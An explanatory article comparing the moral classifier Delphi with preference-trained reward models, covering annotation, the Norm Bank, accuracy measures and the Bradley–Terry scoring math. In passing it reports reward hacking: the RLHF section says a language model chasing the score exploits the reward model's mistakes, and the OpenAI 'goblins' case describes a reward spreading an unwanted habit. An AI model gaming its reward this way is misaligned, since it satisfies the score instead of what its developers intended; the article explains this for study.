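# Moral classifiers such as Delphi and preference-trained reward models: two ways of modelling human moral judgement

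## What are moral classifiers and reward models, and what was each built for?

A moral classifier is a model that predicts the moral label people would give to a described action, such as "wrong" for stealing a neighbour's lawnmower. A reward model gives each answer to a prompt a single number, and is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score the preferred one higher. Both learn from human judgements, and both normally start out as a language model, a program that has learned the patterns of written text. The best-known moral classifier is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and the University of Washington released in October 2021. Reward models are less visible because they are mainly used to train other models, including chatbots such as ChatGPT.

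### Annotation, training and testing

Work on either kind of model begins with annotation, in which researchers pay or ask people, called annotators, to label examples. A label can be a verdict on a single case, such as "rude" for "ignoring a phone call from your friend", or a comparison, such as marking one of two chatbot replies as better.

A training program then feeds each labelled example to the model, measures how far the output lies from the annotator's label, and adjusts the model's parameters (the many numbers that determine its output) to shrink the gap. It repeats this over the whole set, often several times. Researchers rarely start with an untrained model, because even a million labels are too few to learn English from. Instead, they take a language model already trained on a very large body of text and continue training it on the labelled set, which is called fine-tuning. Jiang,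 Hwang and colleagues describe two rounds of fine-tuning in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the version of their work published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The first round, on questions about everyday life, had turned T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, into a model called UNICORN. The Delphi team then fine-tuned UNICORN on moral judgements. They wanted the model to learn common sense first because moral verdicts often depend on it. For example, judging whether to let a child touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing what live wires do.

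Delphi's held-out accuracy was 92.8%, meaning that it matched the annotators' labels on 92.8% of the examples kept out of its training. Researchers test on such examples to find out whether a model has learned something general or only memorised its training data. Because the annotators' answers count as correct, a model that reproduced a prejudice common among them would score higher for it. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi's annotators were primarily educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

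### One question asked two ways

Delphi judges a described action, and its verdict changes with the circumstances mentioned in the description. The first paper on the system, *Delphi* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), includes the example of ignoring a friend's call. The system classed "Ignoring a phone call from your friend" as −1 (bad), with the text "It's rude". Adding "during your working hours" changed the class to 0 (discretionary, meaning that the choice is up to the person) and the text to "It's ok". Ignoring a call from a friend "who you just had a fight with" was also discretionary ("It's reasonable").

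Suppose someone tells a chatbot about the ignored call and asks whether it was wrong, and the chatbot produces two replies. One calls the behaviour rude and recommends an apology. The other asks whether the person was busy and suggests ringing back in the evening. An annotator has to choose the better reply and picks the second. We can't tell from this choice whether the annotator thinks ignoring the call was wrong. The annotator may have thought it harmless, or thought it rude but found the second reply kinder, more useful or better written. Two annotators who disagree about the call could easily make the same choice, and an annotator who disliked both replies would still have to pick one.

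Moral content is therefore only one of the things that can affect a comparison between replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) lists eleven yes-or-no items that annotators recorded about a reply for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. One is whether the reply "expresses moral judgment". Others include invented facts, violent content and failure to follow the instruction. Annotators chose between replies by judging each as a whole.

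### From verdict datasets to Delphi

The work that led to Delphi took shape in 2020, when several groups published collections of moral verdicts. Forbes and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, collected "rules of thumb", short statements of social norms about everyday situations. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced ETHICS, a set of scenarios about justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. They found that language models at the time had a "promising but incomplete" ability to predict basic moral judgements. They also thought a model that could make such predictions might one day be used to steer a chatbot's output.

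The Delphi team merged these two collections with others into the Commonsense Norm Bank (Norm Bank), which holds 1.7 million judgements. They argued that this was needed because general language models did not learn enough about morality from ordinary text. In 2021 they reported 92.1% accuracy for Delphi and 52.3% for GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, when GPT-3 was given no examples. Careful prompting raised GPT-3 to 83.9%, so much of the first gap came from how the researchers put the question. The journal version adds GPT-4, at 79.5% without examples. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so that gap may not hold for the models of 2026.

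### From video clips to chatbots

Reward models were built to solve a different problem. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things out, receives a number called a reward for each attempt, and adjusts itself to earn more. Someone has to supply the rule that sets the reward. In a video game, the score is enough, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out that no one knows how to write such a rule for scrambling an egg or cleaning a table. A crude rule can lead the program to satisfy the rule without doing what people wanted.

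Christiano and colleagues used people's preferences to learn a rule for scoring a program's behaviour. Annotators watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one they preferred. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the program trained on the model's scores while annotators compared new clips. Scoring every attempt by hand would have taken people far too long. With the reward model, they had to look at less than 1% of what the program did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The researchers chose comparisons over absolute scores because people found them easier to give in some domains and they were just as useful for learning.

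Applied to chatbots, the method goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues set out the version that became standard:

1. Annotators write model answers to prompts, and a language model (here GPT-3) undergoes fine-tuning on them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produces between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Annotators rank them, every ranking breaks down into pairs, and a reward model learns to predict which answer of a pair the annotators preferred.
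3. The language model answers further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards higher scores. A penalty holds it near the model from step 1, because a model that chases the score without restraint ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

About 40 contractors annotated the data. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, even though GPT-3 had 175 billion.

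OpenAI also tested its reward models on people they had not learned from. It split the annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for annotators whose choices had been in the training data. The annotators agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, which left the models little room to do better. Delphi's 92.8% is not directly comparable because it measures something different.

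### Prediction and training signal

Delphi takes a situation that a person types in and returns a moral verdict for them to read. The scientific question is how well that verdict matches what people would have answered. A reward model also predicts human judgements, but its scores are used to train a chatbot, and hardly any of the chatbot's users ever see them. Its value depends on how the chatbot behaves after many rounds of this training. Because the training favours whatever scores well, it can amplify a small bias that would go unnoticed in a single prediction.

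Moral classifiers and reward models differ more in how they are used than in how they work. Other researchers have used Delphi to keep a program from harmful actions in text-based games, and Jiang and colleagues used it to choose the most considerate sentences for a story generator. In such cases, a moral classifier does much of what a reward model does. Still, the intended purpose of each matters when judging it. Jiang and colleagues explain Delphi's purpose using a distinction from moral philosophy.

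Descriptive ethics studies what people judge to be right or wrong, while prescriptive ethics studies what they ought to do. "Most Americans find it rude to ignore a friend's call" is a descriptive claim. A survey could settle it, and someone who ignores calls with a clear conscience could accept the result. "You shouldn't ignore a friend's call" is a prescriptive claim, which a survey can't settle. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues drew the line somewhat differently, using descriptive ethics to mean people's judgements of concrete situations and prescriptive ethics to mean abstract axioms such as "thou shalt not kill". This combines the distinction between a report and a directive with the distinction between a single case and a general rule. The two are separate, since "don't ignore this call" is a directive about a single case.

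The journal version links the approach to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed presenting many people with many moral cases and looking for patterns in their judgements. Jiang and colleagues see Delphi as a large-scale attempt at this. They give two reasons for preferring it to programming in a few principles. Principles conflict in real cases (lying to spare a loved one's feelings is kind but dishonest), and a researcher who selects the principles brings in more personal values than one who collects other people's verdicts. They acknowledge that some value-laden choices remain. They also acknowledge that Rawls later wanted principles of justice to correct the patterns in people's judgements, while Delphi by itself only learns those patterns.

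On the descriptive reading, the 92.8% is evidence only about what a certain group of Americans would answer. Jiang and colleagues accept this. They released the Norm Bank without endorsing its judgements, and they write that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to be an authority on daily ethical decisions. But a person telling others how to behave would also write "It's rude", so a reader has to know where the sentence came from to take it as a forecast of what people would answer.

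Reward models fall on both sides of this distinction. The comparisons describe what some people preferred, but the training then makes a chatbot behave accordingly. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT followed the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the annotators and OpenAI's own researchers, rather than "human values" in any broader sense. While collecting training data, OpenAI asked annotators to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful. In the final evaluations it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, and the same person could reasonably choose differently under the two instructions.

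### Where each stands in late 2026

The leading laboratories still train their models partly on comparisons, though they publish few details. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) lists "human-preference data" among the training material. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, the company employs crowd workers for "preference selection", but the card's section on training does not explain how their selections are used.

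Written principles have become more prominent. According to the same card, Claude's later training aims for behaviour in line with the values in a published document. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that this document, *Claude's Constitution*, plays "a crucial role" in training. Principles can also be combined with comparisons, using an AI system as the annotator. In a method that Anthropic described in 2024, Claude ranked its own replies by how well they fitted a list of character traits, and Anthropic trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on the rankings. More recently, Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science blog that it aligns Claude partly through documents written to accord with the constitution and through demonstrations of good behaviour. Its impression was that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations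 alone.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is similarly brief. It credits the model's better alignment in part to changes in "grading during reinforcement learning", but its section on training does not identify who or what does the grading. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is more revealing. It traces ChatGPT's overuse of goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with the creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to conversations in which nobody had selected that personality. OpenAI does not explain whether the reward was based on human comparisons, so the case is evidence about reward signals generally and not about annotators' tastes.

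*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys a family of newer methods that drop the separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Another, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, needs only a "good" or "bad" label on individual answers. These labels are close to the verdicts of a moral classifier, but they apply to answers rather than actions.

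Dedicated moral classifiers have no comparable place. The training sections of the Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra cards mention none. The closest equivalents are the safety classifiers OpenAI used in 2026 to screen GPT-5.6's training data, but these look for harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors, rather than predict what people find wrong. Smaller research groups may well still train moral classifiers, and Delphi's code, models and data remain open. Datasets of moral verdicts are also used to test general-purpose models. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses 400 rules of thumb from *Social Chemistry 101*, each labelled by 50 annotators (100 annotators in all), to compare language models' answers with a range of human ones.

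## How does Delphi turn people's moral judgements into verdicts?

The Delphi team built the Norm Bank entirely from existing collections of moral judgements. They kept the labels and used templates to rewrite each entry as a question with an answer. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) write in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that the Norm Bank inherits the judgements "as is". Delphi then learned to produce the answer from the question.

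### The source collections

Four collections supply almost all of the Norm Bank's 1,670,620 examples.

| Collection | What it contains | Examples in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb about everyday situations | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Short stories in which a character follows or breaks a norm | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Online posts, some of them offensive | 28,242 |
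| ETHICS (short scenarios only) | Everyday acts described in one or two sentences | 20,948 |

The remaining 28,296 examples come from a fifth collection, Scruples. In each, the task is to choose the more acceptable of two actions, though the team did not intend Delphi to be used for such comparisons.

Social Chemistry makes up about 87% of the total. Its situations come from two Reddit forums, the newspaper advice column Dear Abby, and a set of five-sentence stories. In one of the forums, "Am I the Asshole?", people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Crowdworkers read a one-sentence situation and wrote rules of thumb about it. Each rule combines a judgement, such as "it's rude", with an action, such as "running the blender at 5am". The collection also labels each action as good, discretionary or bad, and Delphi takes its three classes from these labels.

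The other three collections have only two classes, so every "discretionary" label in the Norm Bank comes from Social Chemistry. For Moral Stories, crowdworkers received a norm and wrote one action that respected it and one that violated it. The Delphi team labelled the first good and the second bad, so these labels come from the instructions given to the writer, not from a separate judgement of the finished action. For Social Bias Frames, the team rephrased each post as the act of posting it. They labelled the act bad if the post was offensive or lewd and good otherwise, even if the post was bland. They included this collection to counter racism and sexism in the rest of the data.

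By design, ETHICS contains only scenarios that people would agree on, and it leaves out subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. The Delphi team used only the short scenarios; the longer ones run to as many as six paragraphs.

### One rule of thumb, several examples

One of the Social Chemistry rules allows people to change plans if there's a good reason. Its author was responding to a situation about someone annoyed by sudden changes of plan. The conversion separates the judgement ("It's okay") from the action and puts the action into four forms:

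1. the action alone: "Change plans if there's a good reason";
2. a question: "Can I change plans if there's a good reason?";
3. the action followed by the situation that prompted the rule;
4. a question containing both the action and the situation.

All four have the same answer, "It's okay". The team also varied tense, punctuation and capital letters ("eating pizza", "ate pizza", "eat pizza") so that small changes in wording would not affect the model's answers. The templates sometimes produce ungrammatical questions, such as "Is I used the food with permission a good behavior?", which came from an ETHICS scenario.

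Moral Stories entries have six forms because the templates can also add the character's intention. Entries from ETHICS and Social Bias Frames have two. The 1.7 million examples therefore come from far fewer human judgements. If every entry appears once in each of its forms, the 1.16 million examples about situations come from about 291,500 labelled actions, some 243,000 of them from Social Chemistry. This estimate is plausible because the published sizes divide evenly by the number of forms.

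Social Chemistry's rules also supply 477,514 statements for Delphi to agree or disagree with. These statements use the whole rule. Jiang and colleagues give the example "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend", with the answer "Yes, it's ok". A largely automatic procedure then swaps the judgement for an opposite one, producing "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend", with the answer "No, it's ok". The same procedure turns the rule about plans into the statement that it's wrong to change them for a good reason, and Delphi has to disagree.

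The label on a negated statement is based on the assumption that a person who asserts a rule would reject its opposite. This is usually safe, since someone who thinks turning down a trip is okay can't also think it is wrong. But it also means that the statements come in sharply opposed pairs. The rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" is paired with a version in which doing so is rude, but not with one in which it is merely acceptable.

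### What Delphi learns to write

Like the T5 and UNICORN models it is built on, Delphi takes in text and writes text. It writes an action's class as part of its answer rather than using a separate component to classify actions, and tags separate the class from the free text.

For a situation, the class is 1 (good), 0 (discretionary) or −1 (bad). The free text is more specific and may name a quality ("it's rude"), give or refuse permission, or state a duty. For a statement, the class is agree or disagree, and the free text is a short reply, such as "no, women can" to "women cannot be scientists". Only Social Chemistry has free text written by crowdworkers. In the other collections, the text is based on the class. For ETHICS and Social Bias Frames, the Delphi team chose a matching phrase from a list they had written.

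Training uses the standard objective for a model that writes text. It looks for the parameters θ that make this sum as small as possible:

L(θ) = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the question and y is the answer in the Norm Bank, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). p(yₜ | …) is the probability the model gives the correct next token, given the question and the earlier tokens of the answer. The sum runs over every token of every training answer. If the annotated class is "bad", that token adds about 0.1 to the sum when the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when the model gives it a probability of 0.1.

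The formula has no term for right and wrong, or for any order among the classes. When the annotator chose "bad", a model that leans towards "good" gets the same penalty as one that leans equally far towards "discretionary". The class and the text are also separate outputs, and they don't always agree. In one example published in 2021, Delphi classed "Drinking soy milk if I'm vegan" as discretionary but wrote "It's good".

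Delphi gives every class a probability, so a program can use these probabilities as well as the final verdict. To choose sentences for a story generator, the team subtracted the probability of "bad" from the probability of "good" and picked the sentence with the highest result.

Four passes through the training data took about 72 hours. The common-sense training that produced UNICORN made little difference. When the team skipped it and trained T5-11B directly on the Norm Bank, three-class accuracy stayed at 80.4%, and accuracy at separating bad from everything else fell from 93.5% to 93.3%. A much smaller T5 still reached 80.0% on three classes. Since such a large change in the model barely affects accuracy, the obstacle is probably in the labels, especially the unclear boundary between good and discretionary.

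### What the accuracy figures measure

In 2021 the team reported these scores on the test set. The last column gives the score for always choosing the most common label, which the team calculated on a similar set of held-out examples.

| Task | Delphi | Most common label every time |
|---|---|---|
| Good, discretionary or bad | 79.6% | 40.6% |
| Good and discretionary merged, against bad | 92.6% | 66.1% |
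| Agree or disagree with a statement | 98.0% | 50.0% |

Jiang and colleagues merged the "good" and "discretionary" classes because the boundary between them is often unclear. Eating apples is good, for example, but Delphi classed it as discretionary, and few people would call that a serious mistake. Merging the classes removes 13 of the 20.4 percentage points of error, so nearly two thirds of Delphi's mistakes on three classes were confusions between good and discretionary. In the rest, Delphi classed a bad action as acceptable or an acceptable action as bad.

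Whether those confusions matter depends on the use. Someone who wants to stop a program from doing harm only needs to separate "bad" from the other two labels. But calling an action good recommends it, while calling it discretionary leaves people free to do something else, and a model that never told the two apart could still score 100% after merging. Merging also makes it easier to score well by always choosing the most common label, as the last column shows. Compared with that baseline, Delphi makes about 66% fewer errors on three classes and 78% fewer after merging. The improvement is real, but smaller than the rise in accuracy from 79.6% to 92.6% suggests.

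The automatic negation probably contributed to the 98.0% score. Half the statements are rules that a person wrote, and the other half are rules with the judgement swapped. A model can often tell them apart by how naturally the judgement fits the action. Hardly anyone would write that it is rude to protect other people's feelings, so even a model that has only learned how people write could recognise the sentence as odd. The paired judgements are also stark opposites, so the model has no close cases to decide. GPT-3's results also suggest that the statements are easier. With 30 examples in its prompt, it scored 82.2% on statements and 68.9% on situations with the classes merged, even though blind guessing would score lower on statements.

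The 92.8% in the journal version comes from a different procedure. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a match with the crowdworkers' labels, but according to their methods section, they asked new workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whether Delphi's free-text answers were plausible. Three workers assessed each of 1,000 randomly chosen examples for each of the two question types. The majority found the answers plausible for 91.2% of situations and 94.3% of statements, which average to 92.8%.

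Plausibility is a looser standard than a match, so the 79.6% is the stricter measure of how well Delphi reproduces the original labels. An evaluator could accept both "it's good" and "it's okay" for eating apples, and someone who has just read an answer may accept it even if they would have written a different one. The team collected no demographic information about these evaluators, so it's unclear how closely they resembled the people who wrote the labels.

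GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples, while Delphi had trained on nearly 1.4 million. Even the older GPT-3 reached 82.8% with 30 examples in its prompt. So at least part of Delphi's lead over GPT-4 came from being trained on the kind of answer the Norm Bank uses.

Jiang and colleagues report that a model trained on 0.1% of the Norm Bank's training examples, or about 1,400, reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 93.2% when trained on the full set. The earlier paper shows that the team ran this test on the smaller T5, not on Delphi itself. Such high accuracy from so few examples suggests that the language model already contained much of the relevant knowledge, and that the first examples mainly taught it to express that knowledge in the required form.

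The kind of example also affected performance. The team trained one model on simple situations such as "speaking", which make up about 7% of the data. They trained another on a random 1% of the data, which included situations with more context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The second model scored 89.7% and the first 87.1%, even though the second had only about a seventh as much training data.

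### What happens when context is added

As with the ignored phone call, added circumstances can change Delphi's verdict. In the best-known example, Delphi answered "it's wrong" to "killing a bear", "it's okay" to "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" to "killing a bear to please a child". Delphi also accepted mowing the lawn late at night "if you live in the middle of nowhere", while GPT-3 still condemned it.

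The team tested Delphi on 259 situations, which they wrote by taking simple actions and adding or changing the context. Delphi's verdicts were correct for 88.7% of them. The journal version reports a 16.1-point lead over GPT-3, based on the 72.6% GPT-3 scored with 30 examples in the prompt. GPT-3 scored higher with only three examples, at 75.4%, which reduces Delphi's lead to 13.3 points.

Jiang and colleagues also checked how the verdict changed when they added context. It always moved in the same direction as people's judgements, but agreement fell to 74.5% when they also counted the size of the move. For example, on the three-step scale, people might move from "bad" to "discretionary" while the model moves from "bad" to "good". Both judgements become more lenient, but the model now rates as good something that people only tolerate.

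These results show that Delphi uses the circumstances in a description. They are weaker evidence of how it handles queries from the public, because the people who built the model also wrote the situations. It could misjudge unusual combinations. Jiang and colleagues cite "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as the sort of query on which Delphi makes mistakes that people rarely make. Creating jobs sounds good, as saving a child does, but it comes nowhere near outweighing genocide. A person sees this by comparing the two. Delphi was trained to produce the final label, and no example in the Norm Bank shows the weighing that led to one.

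### How later models do on similar tasks

The nearest recent equivalent to Delphi's test is *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026), which tested four general models on short scenarios from ETHICS, one of Delphi's sources, using ten ways of wording the prompt. With the best wording for each model, GPT-4.1 agreed with the dataset's labels 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 94%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 93% and DeepSeek-V3.1 92%. None of the models had special training for the task, although some prompts included five worked examples.

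They also held up when small edits changed the circumstances. Thomas and colleagues made 200 pairs of scenarios. The edit should reverse the verdict in half of them and leave it unchanged in the other half, which catches a model that reacts to every new detail. GPT-4.1's accuracy dropped by only 1.5 to 2.5 points with its three steadiest prompts. Long Reddit dilemmas were much harder. The best model reached 66% when choosing among five answers about who was to blame.

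We can't use these figures to rank the models against Delphi, because the ETHICS scenarios are uncontroversial by design and have only two possible answers. The scenarios have also been public since 2020, so the models may have been trained on some of them. But the results weaken the Delphi team's case for teaching models morality from a special collection such as the Norm Bank, since general models now do well on brief, clear-cut cases without one.

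Even in 2023, how closely a model appeared to match people's moral judgements depended greatly on the measure. GPT-3.5 was 79.4% accurate on the Norm Bank, yet *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a study in which its ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's at 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. Accuracy requires the exact label, but a correlation is high if the model's ratings rise and fall roughly in step with people's, even if they are all too harsh.

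In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), language models came closer to the average human rating than nearly every individual participant did. This makes sense because any one person has idiosyncratic views, while a model trained on the writing of millions has a good chance of coming close to the average. But a model that does well in one country may not do well in others. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, and found that the models made societies look more alike than they are. GPT-4o scored 94.3% on the commonsense part of *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese ethics dataset, so poor performance outside English doesn't fully explain the error.

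In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), the open-source models rated behaviour as more wrong than people did, while the closed models, except Claude, came close to human ratings. Every model's answers varied less than people's.

Training on a particular set of labels can still help a model reproduce them. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) compared general models with BERT, a small language model from 2018, fine-tuned to detect whether a Reddit comment had any moral content. BERT did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4, scoring 0.81 against 0.77 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 63% of the comments without moral content, and BERT 23%. Detecting moral content is a different task from giving a verdict, but BERT's advantage resembles Delphi's, because a fine-tuned model learns how its annotators applied the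 labels.

### What a verdict reports

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) places Delphi among early efforts that treated morality as a prediction problem. Delphi predicts the label its pool of annotators would give, so if they would call an action rude, "It's rude" would be its best answer whether or not they had good reasons.

The labels in Delphi's agree/disagree task come from crowdworkers' rules of thumb, or from automatic reversals of them. Jiang and colleagues explain a label as whether "general society" agrees with the statement, but it isn't based on a survey of society.

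Delphi's "bad" class (−1) does not always mean immoral. The model put "Drinking milk if I'm lactose intolerant" in this class, along with "Mixing bleach with ammonia", for which its free-text answer was "It is dangerous". Delphi's team deliberately included a wide range of social and moral judgements, citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent boundary between morality and convention. The class can therefore stand for cruelty, bad manners or a health risk, and only the free text hints at which.

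## How does a reward model turn comparisons into a score, and what does the score leave out?

Annotators compare answers in pairs, but the reward model trained on their choices can score a single answer. To make this possible, researchers assume that every answer has a hidden score and that these scores determine how often people choose one answer over another. They then train the model to produce the scores that best fit the recorded choices.

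### One prompt, two answers, one choice

A training example consists of a prompt, the answer the annotator chose and the one they rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on chatbots. A user asks whether the chatbot knows who the South African president is. The annotator preferred an answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa and recommends checking recent sources to one that is just "Jacob Zuma". As with the replies about the ignored phone call, the example doesn't include the reason for the choice.

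The network is a language model with a different ending. Normally, its last layer converts an internal representation of the text into probabilities for the next token. Researchers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number. The representation is a long list of numbers, or features (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta). The new layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

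r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Here x is the prompt, y is one answer, the φs are the features and the ws are the weights. Training adjusts the weights, and usually also changes the features by adjusting the rest of the network. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually make only one pass through the comparisons because a reward model easily overfits, meaning it memorises its examples.

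The network reads one answer at a time. To compare two answers, a program runs it twice and subtracts one score from the other.

### From scores to probabilities

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It turns each score r into a positive quantity, e to the power r, and gives each answer a share of the choices in proportion to it:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

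Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) leaves only the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are equal. Rho and Lee (2025) give a standard justification for this curve in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*. They assume that an annotator's impression of an answer is its score plus a random error, and that the annotator picks the answer that makes the stronger impression. If the errors have a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, these assumptions give exactly the logistic function.

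Suppose answer A scores 3.1 and answer B scores 2.0. The difference is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is 0.75, so the model predicts a 75% chance that an annotator will prefer A.

Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into something to minimise. Each comparison contributes

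L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

In the example, the loss is 0.29 if the annotator chose A and 1.39 if the annotator chose B. Training corrects the difference between the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected option. That probability is 0.25 if the annotator chose A and 0.75 if the annotator chose B, so the less expected choice, B, produces a correction three times as large.

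If 100 people compared two answers, A and B, and 75 chose A, a score difference of 1.1 would fit their choices best. The difference therefore reflects how reliably people choose one answer over the other, not how much better it is. If everyone prefers an answer to a copy with one spelling mistake, the training loss keeps falling as the answer's score rises further above the copy's, however trivial the mistake.

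In practice, many pairs of answers have only one recorded choice. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts this with chess ratings, which use a similar method. Chess has far fewer players than games, so each player's rating is based on many results, whereas a preference dataset has about as many answers as comparisons. An answer's score therefore depends heavily on what the network has learned from other answers.

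### Why the score has no zero point

Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives 13.1 and 12.0, and subtracting 5 gives −1.9 and −3.0. The difference is still 1.1, so the prediction and the loss stay the same. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that this holds even with a different constant for every prompt, which makes the zero level "arbitrary for each prompt". The scale is not arbitrary in this way, because doubling both scores would double the difference and raise the prediction from 75% to 90%.

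Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get back at a neighbour whose dog barks all night. One reply suggests slashing the neighbour's tyres, and the other suggests poisoning the dog. An annotator who finds both appalling still has to choose, and picks the tyres. Someone else asks how to raise the matter politely and gets two decent replies, one a little warmer than the other. If annotators favour the tyres and the warmer reply equally often, a reward model can fit both pairs by scoring the preferred reply 3.1 and the other 2.0. The advice to slash tyres then has the same score as the warm, sensible reply. The comparisons don't rule this out, because they record only which reply in each pair annotators preferred, not whether they found either acceptable.

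A preference dataset can omit judgements that its makers have already made. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes comparisons made by a fixed rule instead of by annotators. When the supplied text did not contain the answer to a question, the rule preferred a response that declined to answer over one that tried. If both declined or both tried, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers discarded all ties, leaving 1,220 of the 3,600 comparisons. This removed pairs in which both responses had behaved correctly as well as pairs in which both had failed.

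A real reward model uses the same weights to produce all its scores, so it does not have a separate constant for each prompt. If training on comparisons across many subjects lowers the scores of cruel responses, the advice to poison the dog will probably score low as well, so a very low score can be a useful warning.

But the comparisons determine only some of the weights. Suppose feature φ₁ measures how cruel the answer is and φ₂ measures whether the prompt is about neighbours. Two answers to the same prompt can differ in φ₁, so annotators' choices constrain its weight. They always share the same φ₂, which cancels when we subtract their scores. The weight on φ₂ could therefore take any value without affecting the loss, yet it raises or lowers the score of every answer to a prompt about neighbours. Liu and colleagues state the general rule that comparisons can identify only what affects differences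 between scores. The rest of the score depends on the network's starting values and other details of training.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows comparisons between answers to different prompts. Such comparisons would constrain the weight of φ₂. They would still leave one constant free, since adding 10 to every score would not change the differences between them. Even a complete ranking of all answers to all prompts would not show which ones are acceptable.

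Developers can set the score's zero point wherever is convenient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) mentions subtracting a running average from the scores, which puts zero at the average answer. If most answers in the set are bad, a bad answer can have a positive score. Finding the boundary between good and bad answers requires other information. Rho and Lee, for example, propose letting annotators reject both answers.

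### What a class probability means and what a reward score means

A moral classifier with two labels can use the same logistic function. It computes a number s for an action and predicts "bad" with probability σ(s). Because each label concerns one action, the formula has no second score to subtract. If s is 1.1, the probability of "bad" is 75%. Adding 10 to s raises the probability to 99.998%, and the loss becomes very large whenever an annotator called such an action acceptable. The labels therefore fix the zero point, the score at which both labels are equally likely. Delphi has three classes and writes them as text, but each of its probabilities also concerns a single action.

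This makes a class probability useful for decisions. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the standard rule for choosing a threshold. Suppose letting a bad action through does nine times as much harm as blocking an acceptable one. The program should then block any action whose probability of being bad is at least 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Someone with different priorities can use the same model with another threshold. The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the actions given a probability of 10% are labelled bad.

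A reward score such as 3.1 can't be used directly as a safety check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the score is not the probability that an answer is correct and must first be converted into one. That conversion requires information about which answers are in fact acceptable, which comparisons don't supply.

Verdicts have the opposite limitation. Delphi gave both "Ignoring a phone call from your friend" and "killing a bear to please a child" a negative label, which doesn't show which act is worse. The classifier's confidence doesn't show this either, because it is an estimate of how likely annotators are to apply the label. Nearly everyone would call pushing into a queue bad, so a good classifier might give that label a probability of 98%. People disagree about mercy killing, so the same classifier might give it 55%, although those who condemn it think it far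 worse than pushing into a queue.

Asking annotators which of two actions is worse would produce a ranking, but it wouldn't measure how much worse one is, because the difference between two Bradley–Terry scores reflects how consistently annotators pick one action over the other.

| | Class probability | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Question put to annotators | Which label fits this action? | Which of these two answers is better? |
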